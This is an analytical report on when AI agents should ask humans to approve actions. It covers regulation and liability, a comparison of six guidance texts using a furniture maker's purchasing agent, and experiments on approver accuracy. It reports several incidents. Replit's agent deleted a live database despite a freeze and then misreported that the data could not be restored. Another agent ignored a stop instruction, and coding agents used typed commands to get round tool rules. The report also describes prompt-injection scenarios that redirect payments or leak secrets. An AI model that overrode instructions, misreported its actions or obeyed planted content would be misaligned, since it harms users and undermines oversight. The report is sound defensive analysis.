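A regulator can use voluntary guidance when it judges whether a firm has met a general duty. For example, a bank that follows a practice the FCA has called poor will find it harder to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA said on 30 November that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators are looking at whether banks' policies on liability for agents are unfair. A bank that could make customers pay for every mistake by an agent would have less reason to build a good approval step.

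Governments can also make following guidance a condition of buying AI. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memo M-25-21, to provide suitable human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. A companion memo on procurement made the requirement relevant to suppliers too. Like Australia's standard for government agencies, the US memo requires oversight without specifying whether a human must approve actions beforehand.

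Contracts can be more exact than laws. A developer who bypasses the confirmation requests in Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model breaches Google's terms, even though no statute requires those requests. A business can also refuse to deal with agents. KBY Technologies, citing The Register, reports that United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised AI bots. Under that ban, a traveller's approval wouldn't give an agent permission to buy a ticket from United.

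Insurance has already made one voluntary security practice hard to avoid, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the manufacturer had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could treat a false statement about human approval of agents' payments the same way, and a company that switched off its approval step after buying cover might have a similar problem.

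Courts can use guidance to decide what care was reasonable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot only gave information, so the case didn't test whether someone should have approved an action, but it suggests that a company will have trouble blaming its agent.

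A company can be liable for negligence even if it follows the usual practice in its industry. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their cargo in a storm that a radio weather forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs had reliable radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable. Someone harmed by an agent could similarly argue that the company should have required human approval, even if few of its competitors did. They could cite Singapore's framework and the guidance from the six cyber security agencies and OWASP to show that the precaution was well known.

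The company would have a decent reply, because American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose one agent payment in 10,000 is wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones. For payments of €5,000, each review prevents an average loss of €0.30 and takes 30 seconds of an employee's time, which costs €0.25 at €30 an hour, so approval is barely worthwhile. For payments of €50,000, each review prevents an average loss of €3 at the same cost, so omitting it would look careless. The company could also cite Anthropic's experiment, in which an automated reviewer stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did, and argue that software was the more careful choice.

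## The same ten actions judged by each text

Few laws specify which agent actions need approval, so companies mostly have to rely on guidance, and the answer depends on which text they follow. Suppose a small furniture maker has an agent that buys timber and hardware. Its job is to compare prices, place orders, pay invoices, arrange deliveries and update supplier records. The price list is a file on the company's own computers, while draft orders and delivery routes are saved in ordering software that the agent connects to. For this company, $80,000 is a lot of money.

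The table applies six texts to ten actions the agent might take. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, so the developer's rules come from Work, an agent made by the French AI company Mistral. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, Work stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. The Singapore column uses version 1.5 of the framework, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) column uses the June 2026 draft, assuming a payment threshold between $80 and $80,000.

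The labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) don't make approval mandatory by themselves, so the MCP column assumes accurate labels, a trusted server, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools and asks before using destructive ones. "Unclear" means two careful readers could disagree.

| Action | 2023 white paper | Mistral's Work | Singapore | Six cyber agencies | MCP labels | FSB draft |
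|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a price list | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Draft an order | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Email a supplier | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Pay $80 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Pay $80,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Delete records that have a backup | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
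| Delete records that have no backup | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Connect to an unknown outside server | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Choose a delivery route twice the usual length | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |

These marks are interpretations of fairly general wording, and a company's lawyers might reasonably change several of them.

### Where the answers differ

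Reading the price list is the only action on which all six texts agree. Five agree on the $80,000 payment, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) labels leave it unclear. Under the MCP reference's definitions, a payment tool isn't destructive, and its label is the same whether the agent pays $80 or $80,000.

The group that reviews the labels is considering whether software should determine some of them while the agent runs, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. A payment server can already ask for confirmation partway through a call (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and could do so for any payment above a set amount.

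Singapore's guidance calls for approval of the $80 payment because its list of irreversible actions includes payments of any size. The white paper is harder to apply because its example of a decision too important to delegate is a large, irreversible transaction, but its section on testing calls financial transactions high-risk without mentioning their size.

The white paper and Singapore's framework also differ on email, which the first treats as an allowed action and the second as an irreversible one. Both positions are defensible, because the risk depends on the message. Asking a supplier whether oak is in stock does little harm, even if the agent asks the wrong supplier, but writing "we accept your quote" may create a contract. The six agencies' checkpoint for data leaving the network covers both messages if read literally, though the agencies probably didn't mean to include every routine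 enquiry.

The change to a supplier's bank details is the most worrying case, because every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account. Someone sorting actions by risk could easily class the edit as harmless, since it changes one field, moves no money and takes seconds to reverse. Singapore's list covers it as a change to sensitive data, and the MCP label covers it because the new number overwrites the old one. The white paper, the joint guidance and the FSB draft cover it only if somebody recognises it as important, high-impact or high-risk.

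When an agent tries to connect to an unknown server, blocking the connection may be better than asking an employee to approve it. The employee has little to judge an unfamiliar address by, and will probably either refuse every request or approve every one. One of IMDA's suggested sample controls is to let agents use only MCP servers on the organisation's approved list. The FSB suggests limiting an agent's contact with outside systems until the firm is confident that the agent can deal with them safely.

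Singapore's framework requires approval for the delivery route because it is long. Work would also ask for approval, but only because the agent is changing something in the ordering software, so it would ask about a normal route too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend software that compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline and triggers "alerts or pauses". It is unclear whether the long route would have to wait for approval under this guidance, because the van can leave after an alert but not during a pause.

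### Five ways to define a trigger

A company can name the actions that need approval, but a harmful action may not be on the list. If the list includes "payments" but not "bank details", an agent can redirect payments by changing the bank details without approval. Mistral's verbs are broad enough to cover nearly every change, but the furniture maker's staff must then approve each order twice, once as a draft and again when the agent sends it.

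Properties such as "irreversible" or "external" are broader, but it can be hard to tell whether an action has one, even when the word sounds factual. The Model Context Protocol blog notes that "external" might mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs. So two programmers could correctly give the same ordering tool different labels.

Value thresholds leave less room for argument, but they miss split payments and harm that has no dollar value when the agent acts. Changing the bank details and deleting ten years of order history both count as $0 transactions.

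Comparing an action with normal behaviour can catch mistakes that no list would include, but it can miss gradual change. If the agent orders 5% more timber each month, no single order looks unusual, yet after 15 months the orders have doubled. A company can reduce this problem by also comparing each order with the one from the same month a year earlier.

The user can also choose which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that appears before some actions, on which the user may be able to refuse, allow the action once, or allow future low-risk actions on the same account. Some personal accounts also have an "always allow" option. Users know how much risk they will accept, so letting them choose suits actions that could harm them. It is much less suitable for actions that could harm other people, such as a supplier who receives a wrong order,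 because those people never agreed to the setting.

It can also be unclear whose choice counts when several people share an agent. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that workspace agents in the messaging app Slack generally use connections that belong to the agent or that its builder set up, because Slack can't pause to authenticate each person who makes a request. An employee who wants to approve every purchase above $50 may therefore be using an agent that someone less cautious configured.

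Most companies will need more than one kind of trigger. The furniture maker could require approval for actions involving bank details, payments above a threshold and delivery routes of unusual distances. But even a good combination has trouble with actions whose risk depends on something the agent's request doesn't show.

### Deleting records that have a backup

Suppose the agent deletes 400 supplier records that look like duplicates, and the company keeps nightly backups for 30 days. Under Singapore's framework, this deletion doesn't need approval because it isn't permanent.

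That is only partly true. If the agent deletes the records at 5 p.m., the backup lacks everything that staff added since 2 a.m. If nobody notices the deletion for six weeks, the last backup containing the records is gone and the deletion can no longer be reversed. An agent could also delete old backups to free up storage and then delete the records. Software that evaluated each step without checking whether the other copy still existed might classify both as harmless.

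The time limit matters for companies that check agents' reversible actions only after they are taken. Dayos, for example, audits a sample of its fully automated actions biweekly, according to IMDA. If a company audits every 14 days but keeps backups for only 7, it will discover about half of the mistaken deletions too late to restore the records, even if the audit covers every deletion.

Having software check the backup each time the agent tries to delete something is therefore safer than classifying all deletions as reversible in advance. The software can confirm that the latest backup contains the same records and that the agent's account can't alter that backup. If either check fails, a person must approve the deletion. MCP's "destructive" label can't make this distinction, because it describes the delete tool and has no information about backups. A client that relies on the label will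 request approval for both deletions, which is safe but sometimes unnecessary.

### Harmless steps that add up to a harmful one

On Monday, the agent reads an email, apparently from the company's timber supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the account number. On Thursday, an $80,000 invoice arrives from the real supplier, and the agent requests approval to pay it. The approver sees the right name, the right amount and an invoice that matches an order, and approves the payment, which goes to whoever sent Monday's email.

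The payment threshold worked as intended, and the approver did nothing obviously careless, but the request left out the one fact that mattered. Requiring approval for Monday's edit would help only if the approver checked the new account number independently of the email, such as by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. An approver who only compared the number with the email would find that they matched.

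The company could also have its software add the history to Thursday's request: "This is the first payment to this account. The agent changed the account number on Monday because of an email." The software can take this from its own records without relying on the model to mention it.

To find such paths in advance, IMDA recommends taint tracing, or mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. For the furniture maker, the map would show that data from any stranger's email could reach the account numbers and, through them, every payment. That is a good reason to require approval for edits to account numbers, even though an edit does no harm until a payment follows.

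Finding the fraud afterwards may be slow. In one scenario in the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker misuses a procurement agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies also warn that agents may combine actions in unexpected sequences that turn minor errors into major ones, so the same problem can occur without an attacker.

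### A read that exposes a password

While looking for prices, the agent opens a spreadsheet in the purchasing folder. The first sheet contains the prices, and the second contains the login for the company's payment account, which an employee put there years ago. None of the six texts would clearly have required approval to open the file. It belongs to purchasing, so it is within the agent's scope. Reading it is normal behaviour, and the tool is correctly labelled read-only.

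The password is now part of the text the model is working with. If the agent later reads a web page containing planted instructions, it could follow them and email the password to a stranger. IMDA notes that the risk is greater if an agent has persistent memory, which can keep sensitive data from one session to the next.

One answer is to require approval before an agent reads a file. IMDA describes a coding agent that can list the files in a folder but needs approval to open any of them. For the furniture maker, this would mean an approval request for every price list, and an approver who saw only the name "Timber prices 2026" would have no reason to refuse.

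It makes more sense to require approval when information leaves the company. The Model Context Protocol blog describes an example rule that blocks open-world tools, such as web search, in any session that has accessed private data. A company could require approval for these tools instead of blocking them. But the same tool opens both harmless and sensitive files, so a label on the tool doesn't show which kind the agent has just read. The group working on the labels is considering labeling tool results too, which would let software mark this one spreadsheet as sensitive.

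Keeping secrets away from the agent is better still. Terminal 3's payroll agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or bank account numbers, which secure hardware handles instead. The six agencies recommend replacing long-lasting passwords with credentials that expire when a job is finished, so a leaked credential soon becomes useless. If an agent has already read a password, changing it will limit the damage, but there is no equivalent remedy for a leaked trade secret.

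### A simple rule for when to ask

None of the six texts gives a way to weigh the benefit of an approval request against its cost. The following rule is this report's own illustration and doesn't come from any of them. Ask for approval when

q × p × L > c

where:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong
- L is the loss that the company can't recover if it is wrong
- q is the chance that the approver catches the error
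- c is the cost of asking, mainly the approver's time and the delay

The left side is the average loss that a request prevents. Suppose 1% of the agent's payments are wrong, each wrong payment is a total loss, the approver catches half of them, and each request costs $5. Asking about the $80,000 payment prevents an average loss of 50% × 1% × $80,000 = $400, so it is clearly worth $5. Asking about the $80 payment prevents an average loss of $0.40, or $0.80 with a perfect approver, which is less than the request costs.

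The result changes as the approver becomes less attentive and q falls. The second row uses the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment.

| Chance of catching the error (q) | Average loss prevented, $80 payment | Average loss prevented, $80,000 payment | Smallest loss worth asking about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.40 | $400 | $1,000 |
| 13.6% | $0.11 | $109 | About $3,700 |
| 1% | Less than $0.01 | $8 | $50,000 |
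| 0.5% | Less than $0.01 | $4 | $100,000 |

For the $80,000 payment, asking remains worthwhile until q falls to about 0.6%, but the rule only compares asking with taking no precaution. Without approval, the average loss on such a payment is $800. An approver who catches 13.6% of errors reduces it to $691, which justifies the $5 cost of asking but leaves most of the risk in place. The company would also need another safeguard, such as software that checks the account number against a confirmed list.

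Asking more often can also lower q. Suppose the company makes ten payments of $80,000 a month and asks only about those. It then considers also asking about 50 payments of $3,000. Each new request would cost $5 and prevent an average loss of $15, so each seems worthwhile on its own. But suppose the extra work reduces the approver's catch rate from 50% to 40% for every payment. The company now gains $350 a month from checking the smaller payments, after the cost of asking, but loses $800 a month because the approver misses more errors in the large ones. Overall, it is $450 a month worse off. A company should therefore estimate q for the whole workload it plans to give its approvers.

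The rule also helps explain the purpose of each trigger. Value thresholds and irreversibility are ways of estimating L, while unusual behaviour is evidence about p. If a wrong delivery route wastes $60 and 1% of ordinary routes are wrong, asking for approval prevents an average loss of $0.30. If 30% of double-length routes are wrong, asking about one of those prevents an average loss of $9, which is more than the $5 cost of asking. The $80 payment becomes worth asking about if something suspicious raises the chance of error above 12.5%.

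For the bank details, L must include the later payments that would go to the wrong account. For a deletion, it must include the cost of restoring the records and any work done since the last backup. Most of the triggers in the six texts concern p or L, and very few concern q.

The rule has serious limits. Companies seldom know p for a new agent. Attackers can also affect p and q together by making a fraudulent request look routine, so that approvers are least likely to catch the requests most likely to be harmful. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $80,000 as equal to a certain loss of $800, so a company that couldn't survive losing $80,000 should require approval in more cases than the rule suggests. If L counts only the company's own losses, it leaves out harm to suppliers and customers.

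### Legal status of the six texts

None of the six texts binds the furniture maker on its own, though its contracts and the law still do.

| Text | Issuer | Date | Who it is for | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* | OpenAI | December 2023 | Model developers, companies that deploy agents, and users | Voluntary |
| Approval rules for Work | Mistral | Current product page, undated | People and organisations that use Work | Voluntary for Mistral, which sets the rules for its own product |
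| *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, version 1.5 | IMDA, Singapore | 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | Organisations that build or buy agents for their own use | Voluntary |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Six cyber security agencies from five countries | 1 May 2026 | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Voluntary |
| MCP tool labels | Model Context Protocol | Introduced March 2025; current revision 28 July 2026 | Developers of clients and servers | Voluntary; a client that claims to conform must distrust labels from untrusted servers |
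| *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* | FSB | Draft 10 June 2026; final version 15 October 2026 | Financial firms, especially their boards and senior managers | Voluntary; firms must still follow local law |

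## How approval is used in practice and whether it catches errors

The cost rule for the furniture maker depends on how often an approver catches a bad action. Researchers have published only a handful of experiments that measure this for AI agents, most of them in 2026. The experiments are small, and most use simulated tasks. There is more data on how often people supervise agents at all, but much of it comes from companies that sell agents.

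### How often people are involved

The largest set of usage figures is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.
- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
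- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% counts any kind of human involvement, not just approval. Anthropic treats it as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a human where manual checks found none. But customers may review an agent's work later in their own software, where Anthropic can't see it.

If the 0.8% figure is right, a person would need to approve only about eight irreversible actions in every 1,000, which is manageable. But nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually undo an edit. For an agent that answers customers' emails, the share of irreversible actions would be far higher. The figure also relies on Claude's judgment of whether each call was reversible, which it made from the call's context without seeing what happened afterwards.

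People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on complex ones. This is consistent with approving each step becoming impractical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

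Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they stepped in before any harm occurred. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so many interruptions had little to do with preventing damage.

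These figures predate August 2026, when an automated reviewer became the default on several Claude Code plans. In separate research on the product, Anthropic estimated that people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Most approval requests concern execution, which people have mostly handed over to the agent.

### Which products ask

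*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents and has a category for autonomy and control. Such an index can record whether a developer describes an approval step, but not whether users read the approval requests.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried tasks on nine agent products and found that the agents very rarely asked users to confirm progress. Most ran the whole task alone. Some paused, but only when they needed something like a password or payment details to continue.

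*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor asked before using their built-in tools to change a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor didn't. A programmer who switches products may therefore no longer be asked to approve these edits, without having chosen that change.

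Independent surveys of organisations are scarce. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 22% of 105 firms used agents that need approval for certain actions. The survey covers only UK finance and has no data on how well approval works.

### What users say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests:

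- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Respondents could choose more than one answer. They were volunteers, many recruited through social media and professional contacts, and people tend to overstate their diligence. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

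Respondents do pay more attention to riskier requests. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Many would never grant access to sensitive data (62%) or full administrator rights (56%), but only 23% ruled out deletion entirely. Many already apply triggers much like those in the guidance, but they rely on their own judgment to do so and approve other requests with little scrutiny.

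### Experiments with people who approve actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were part of the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Participants worked in one of three ways:

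- Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.
- Those who saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer passed on to them blocked 53.9%.
- Those who set standing rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 39.6%, including actions their rules blocked automatically.

In total, people approved 371 of the 791 overreaching actions (47%). In the group with an automated reviewer, the reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, so a person had approved any that went through.

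People who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions until the agent asked. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions, more than the other groups did. This is surprising because they had written the rules themselves, and Yan's experiment can't explain it. Participants reported feeling in control whichever method they used, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a method protects them.

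Overreach in this experiment meant going beyond the task, which isn't always harmful. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was away. The 59.6% average therefore probably understates how often people stop an action they would object to.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction causes the agent to copy the raw invoices into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The furniture maker's approver faced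 the same difficulty on Thursday, after the agent had changed the bank details on Monday.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Hossain and colleagues varied how much the volunteers saw:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
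| The same, plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the request stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and the reviewer could open the records behind that statement. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. Arranging it may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, that difference could be due to chance.

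People also refused more harmless requests as they saw more information. This would matter a great deal in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the short description, they would stop about 4 or 5 harmful requests and refuse 82 harmless ones. With the consequence view, they would stop 7 or 8 and refuse about 140. A company might accept that many mistaken refusals for payments but not for file edits.

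In practice, people would probably refuse fewer requests, harmful or not, because they wouldn't expect half of them to be harmful. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command, compared with the 76% who refused harmful requests under Hossain and colleagues' best version. The gap may have several causes, including different tasks and different people, but expectation is likely one of them, which suggests that the lower figure is closer to everyday use.

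*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among people who hadn't been told to look for trouble. The 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among participants whose only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% had noticed a problem. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work.

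This experiment measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they approved an action, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many people saw each kind of warning. The results do support the idea that an interruption works better than a standing notice, though three-quarters of people still missed the problem.

In the experiment, 6.8% of technical experts noticed a problem with the opening notice, compared with 9.6% of other participants. The difference is too small to show that expertise hurts, but there is no sign that it helped. In a 2010 review of research on older automation, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone doesn't prevent it. IMDA's advice to choose approvers with expertise is still sensible, because people can't judge a command they don't understand.

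### Better explanations and fewer requests

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company checked answers that an agent had already produced. One version of the screen added a checklist of the task's requirements, with links to the evidence. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the checklist and 73% without it. But people's average confidence when they accepted an incorrect answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

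The checklist relied on the agent's own reasoning, so the screen showed a green tick if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a separate record of what the agent had done, which may be why their results were more encouraging, although the tasks also differed. But their consequence view did no better than the plain log when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with each display.

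The effect of asking less often is even less certain. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), extra approval requests improve protection up to a point, after which the reviewer tires and protects less. This pattern explains the furniture maker's loss when it adds 50 small payments to its approver's workload. However, the result comes from a simulation, and the paper calls for a study of real reviewers.

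Yan's results don't show the expected benefit of fewer requests. People who answered 10 blocked slightly less overreach than those who answered 18. But the whole session took about 11 minutes, too short for approval fatigue to develop. A fair test would follow people through weeks of ordinary work with very few bad requests, and none of these experiments did that.

The timing of checks can matter as well as their number. Zhou and colleagues built a model that balances the time a check takes against the work a user must redo if an error goes unnoticed. If an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of 30 and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to repeat 25 steps. A check at step 10 would avoid most of that repetition. In their experiment with 48 people, checks placed using the model cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred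 them.

These checks came after the work was done, so they save time but can't stop an irreversible action. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compares how people handle manipulative websites when they do tasks alone and when they supervise OpenAI's Operator. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

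### The Replit database and other incidents

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and told the agent to ask permission first. The agent deleted the data anyway, then wrongly said that nobody could restore it.

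Lemkin had therefore set an approval rule, but only as an instruction to the model. No software made the deletion wait.

Most of the guidance would have called for approval before this deletion, as it does for deleting records that have no backup, though several of the texts were published after the incident. Singapore's framework is less clear because Lemkin recovered the data, but it would probably still call for approval because the deletion was a high-stakes change to a live system.

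Enforcing the rule in software or keeping the agent away from live data is more useful advice than adding another written requirement, since the agent had already ignored one. Replit chose to keep the agent away from live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

Yan describes a similar case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. In the Australian gym case, too, the agent removed a stranger from the waiting list without asking its user to approve that step.

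Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so, from February 2024 to March 2026. A report could have several causes:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The user had let the agent act without asking | 80 |
| The agent used a typed command to get round a rule on its built-in tools | 77 |
| The model didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
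| The approval request didn't make the effect clear | 31 |

In 28 reports, the agent's software had dropped the user's instruction while shortening the record of a long session. A model better at following instructions would not have prevented those failures, because the instruction was no longer in the record.

Even a short approval request can be unclear. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" agrees to run whatever that file contains, but the request doesn't show the file's contents. Users also turn off protections for good reasons and then forget they did. One person turned off Cursor's delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

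Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover. People are more likely to report serious losses than minor problems, so the share of all agent mistakes that are permanent may be different. The reports also can't show how often approval works, because people rarely file a bug report after reading a request and rejecting it.

### The dispute over scale and blame

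Critics argue that approval can't keep up with the number of agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports this view and says companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents displace the people who are meant to oversee them.

Too many approval requests may even make a system less safe. According to Trębacz and colleagues, some frustrated users of OpenAI's Codex switch to Full Access mode, which removes the software boundary. Others write very broad exceptions. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", although such commands can do almost anything. Zhong and colleagues' 80 reports of agents running unasked suggest that the danger is real outside OpenAI too.

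Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that policymakers should focus their rules on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding an approval requirement. The experiments still support part of its argument, since a person's approval is often weak protection.

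The argument is less convincing for irreversible actions. A user watching an agent can stop a long, mistaken search, but probably can't interrupt a payment that takes half a second. Anthropic's own figures suggest that few actions are irreversible, so requiring approval for them wouldn't create much friction. The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears, because hardly any of the main texts recommends approval for every action.

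Defenders of approval want fewer, better-chosen requests and want organisations to check the people who answer them, for example by using Singapore's measures of override rates and response times. Zhong and colleagues reduce requests with an experimental file system, YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the agent can edit and delete files without asking. YoloFS still requires approval before the agent opens a sensitive file, because reading can't be undone and the agent may already have sent a password it read to someone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less from the user.

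This works well for files, but an email or a bank transfer can't take effect while it is held in a separate area. Those actions still require either asking for approval beforehand or accepting the risk of acting without it.

The second objection is that approval shifts blame onto the user. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Approval requests can easily put users in that position. In Yan's group with standing rules, users had approved 133 (90%) of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and a company reading the log would see those actions as authorised.

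A firm usually remains legally responsible to its customers for what its agent does, but it can still blame the employee who clicked "approve". Auditing approvers could make this worse if the audit covers only their decisions. If an employee approves "Send report.csv to the auditor?", the audit should also cover whether the request gave any sign of what the file contained. If it didn't, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the request.

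### Automated reviewers

Some developers now let an automated reviewer decide many of the requests they once put to users, and this has greatly reduced the number of interruptions. At OpenAI, Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often with the reviewer than with manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
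- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713.
- Of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue after four and stopped to ask the user after three.

With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Cursor reports that its own reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a rate of 93% among Claude Code users, and Anthropic's announcement of the new default put it at 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which is not subject to fatigue, had an even higher rate, approving about 99% of the requests it received. As with Singapore's override rate, the share of planted bad requests that a reviewer stops is a better measure.

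On that measure, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of a set of prompt-injection attacks. These results are far better than people's, though people didn't take the same tests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also checks only actions that would leave the sandbox, so it can't stop an agent from deleting the wrong file inside the sandbox.

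When an automated reviewer screens requests first, harmful ones should make up a larger share of the few that still reach a person, so a habit of clicking "yes" becomes more dangerous. In Yan's experiment, seven of the ten requests the reviewer passed to people were overreach, and people still approved 46% of those. The reviewer gave no reasons. Telling the approver why a request looked suspicious might help, but Yan didn't test that.
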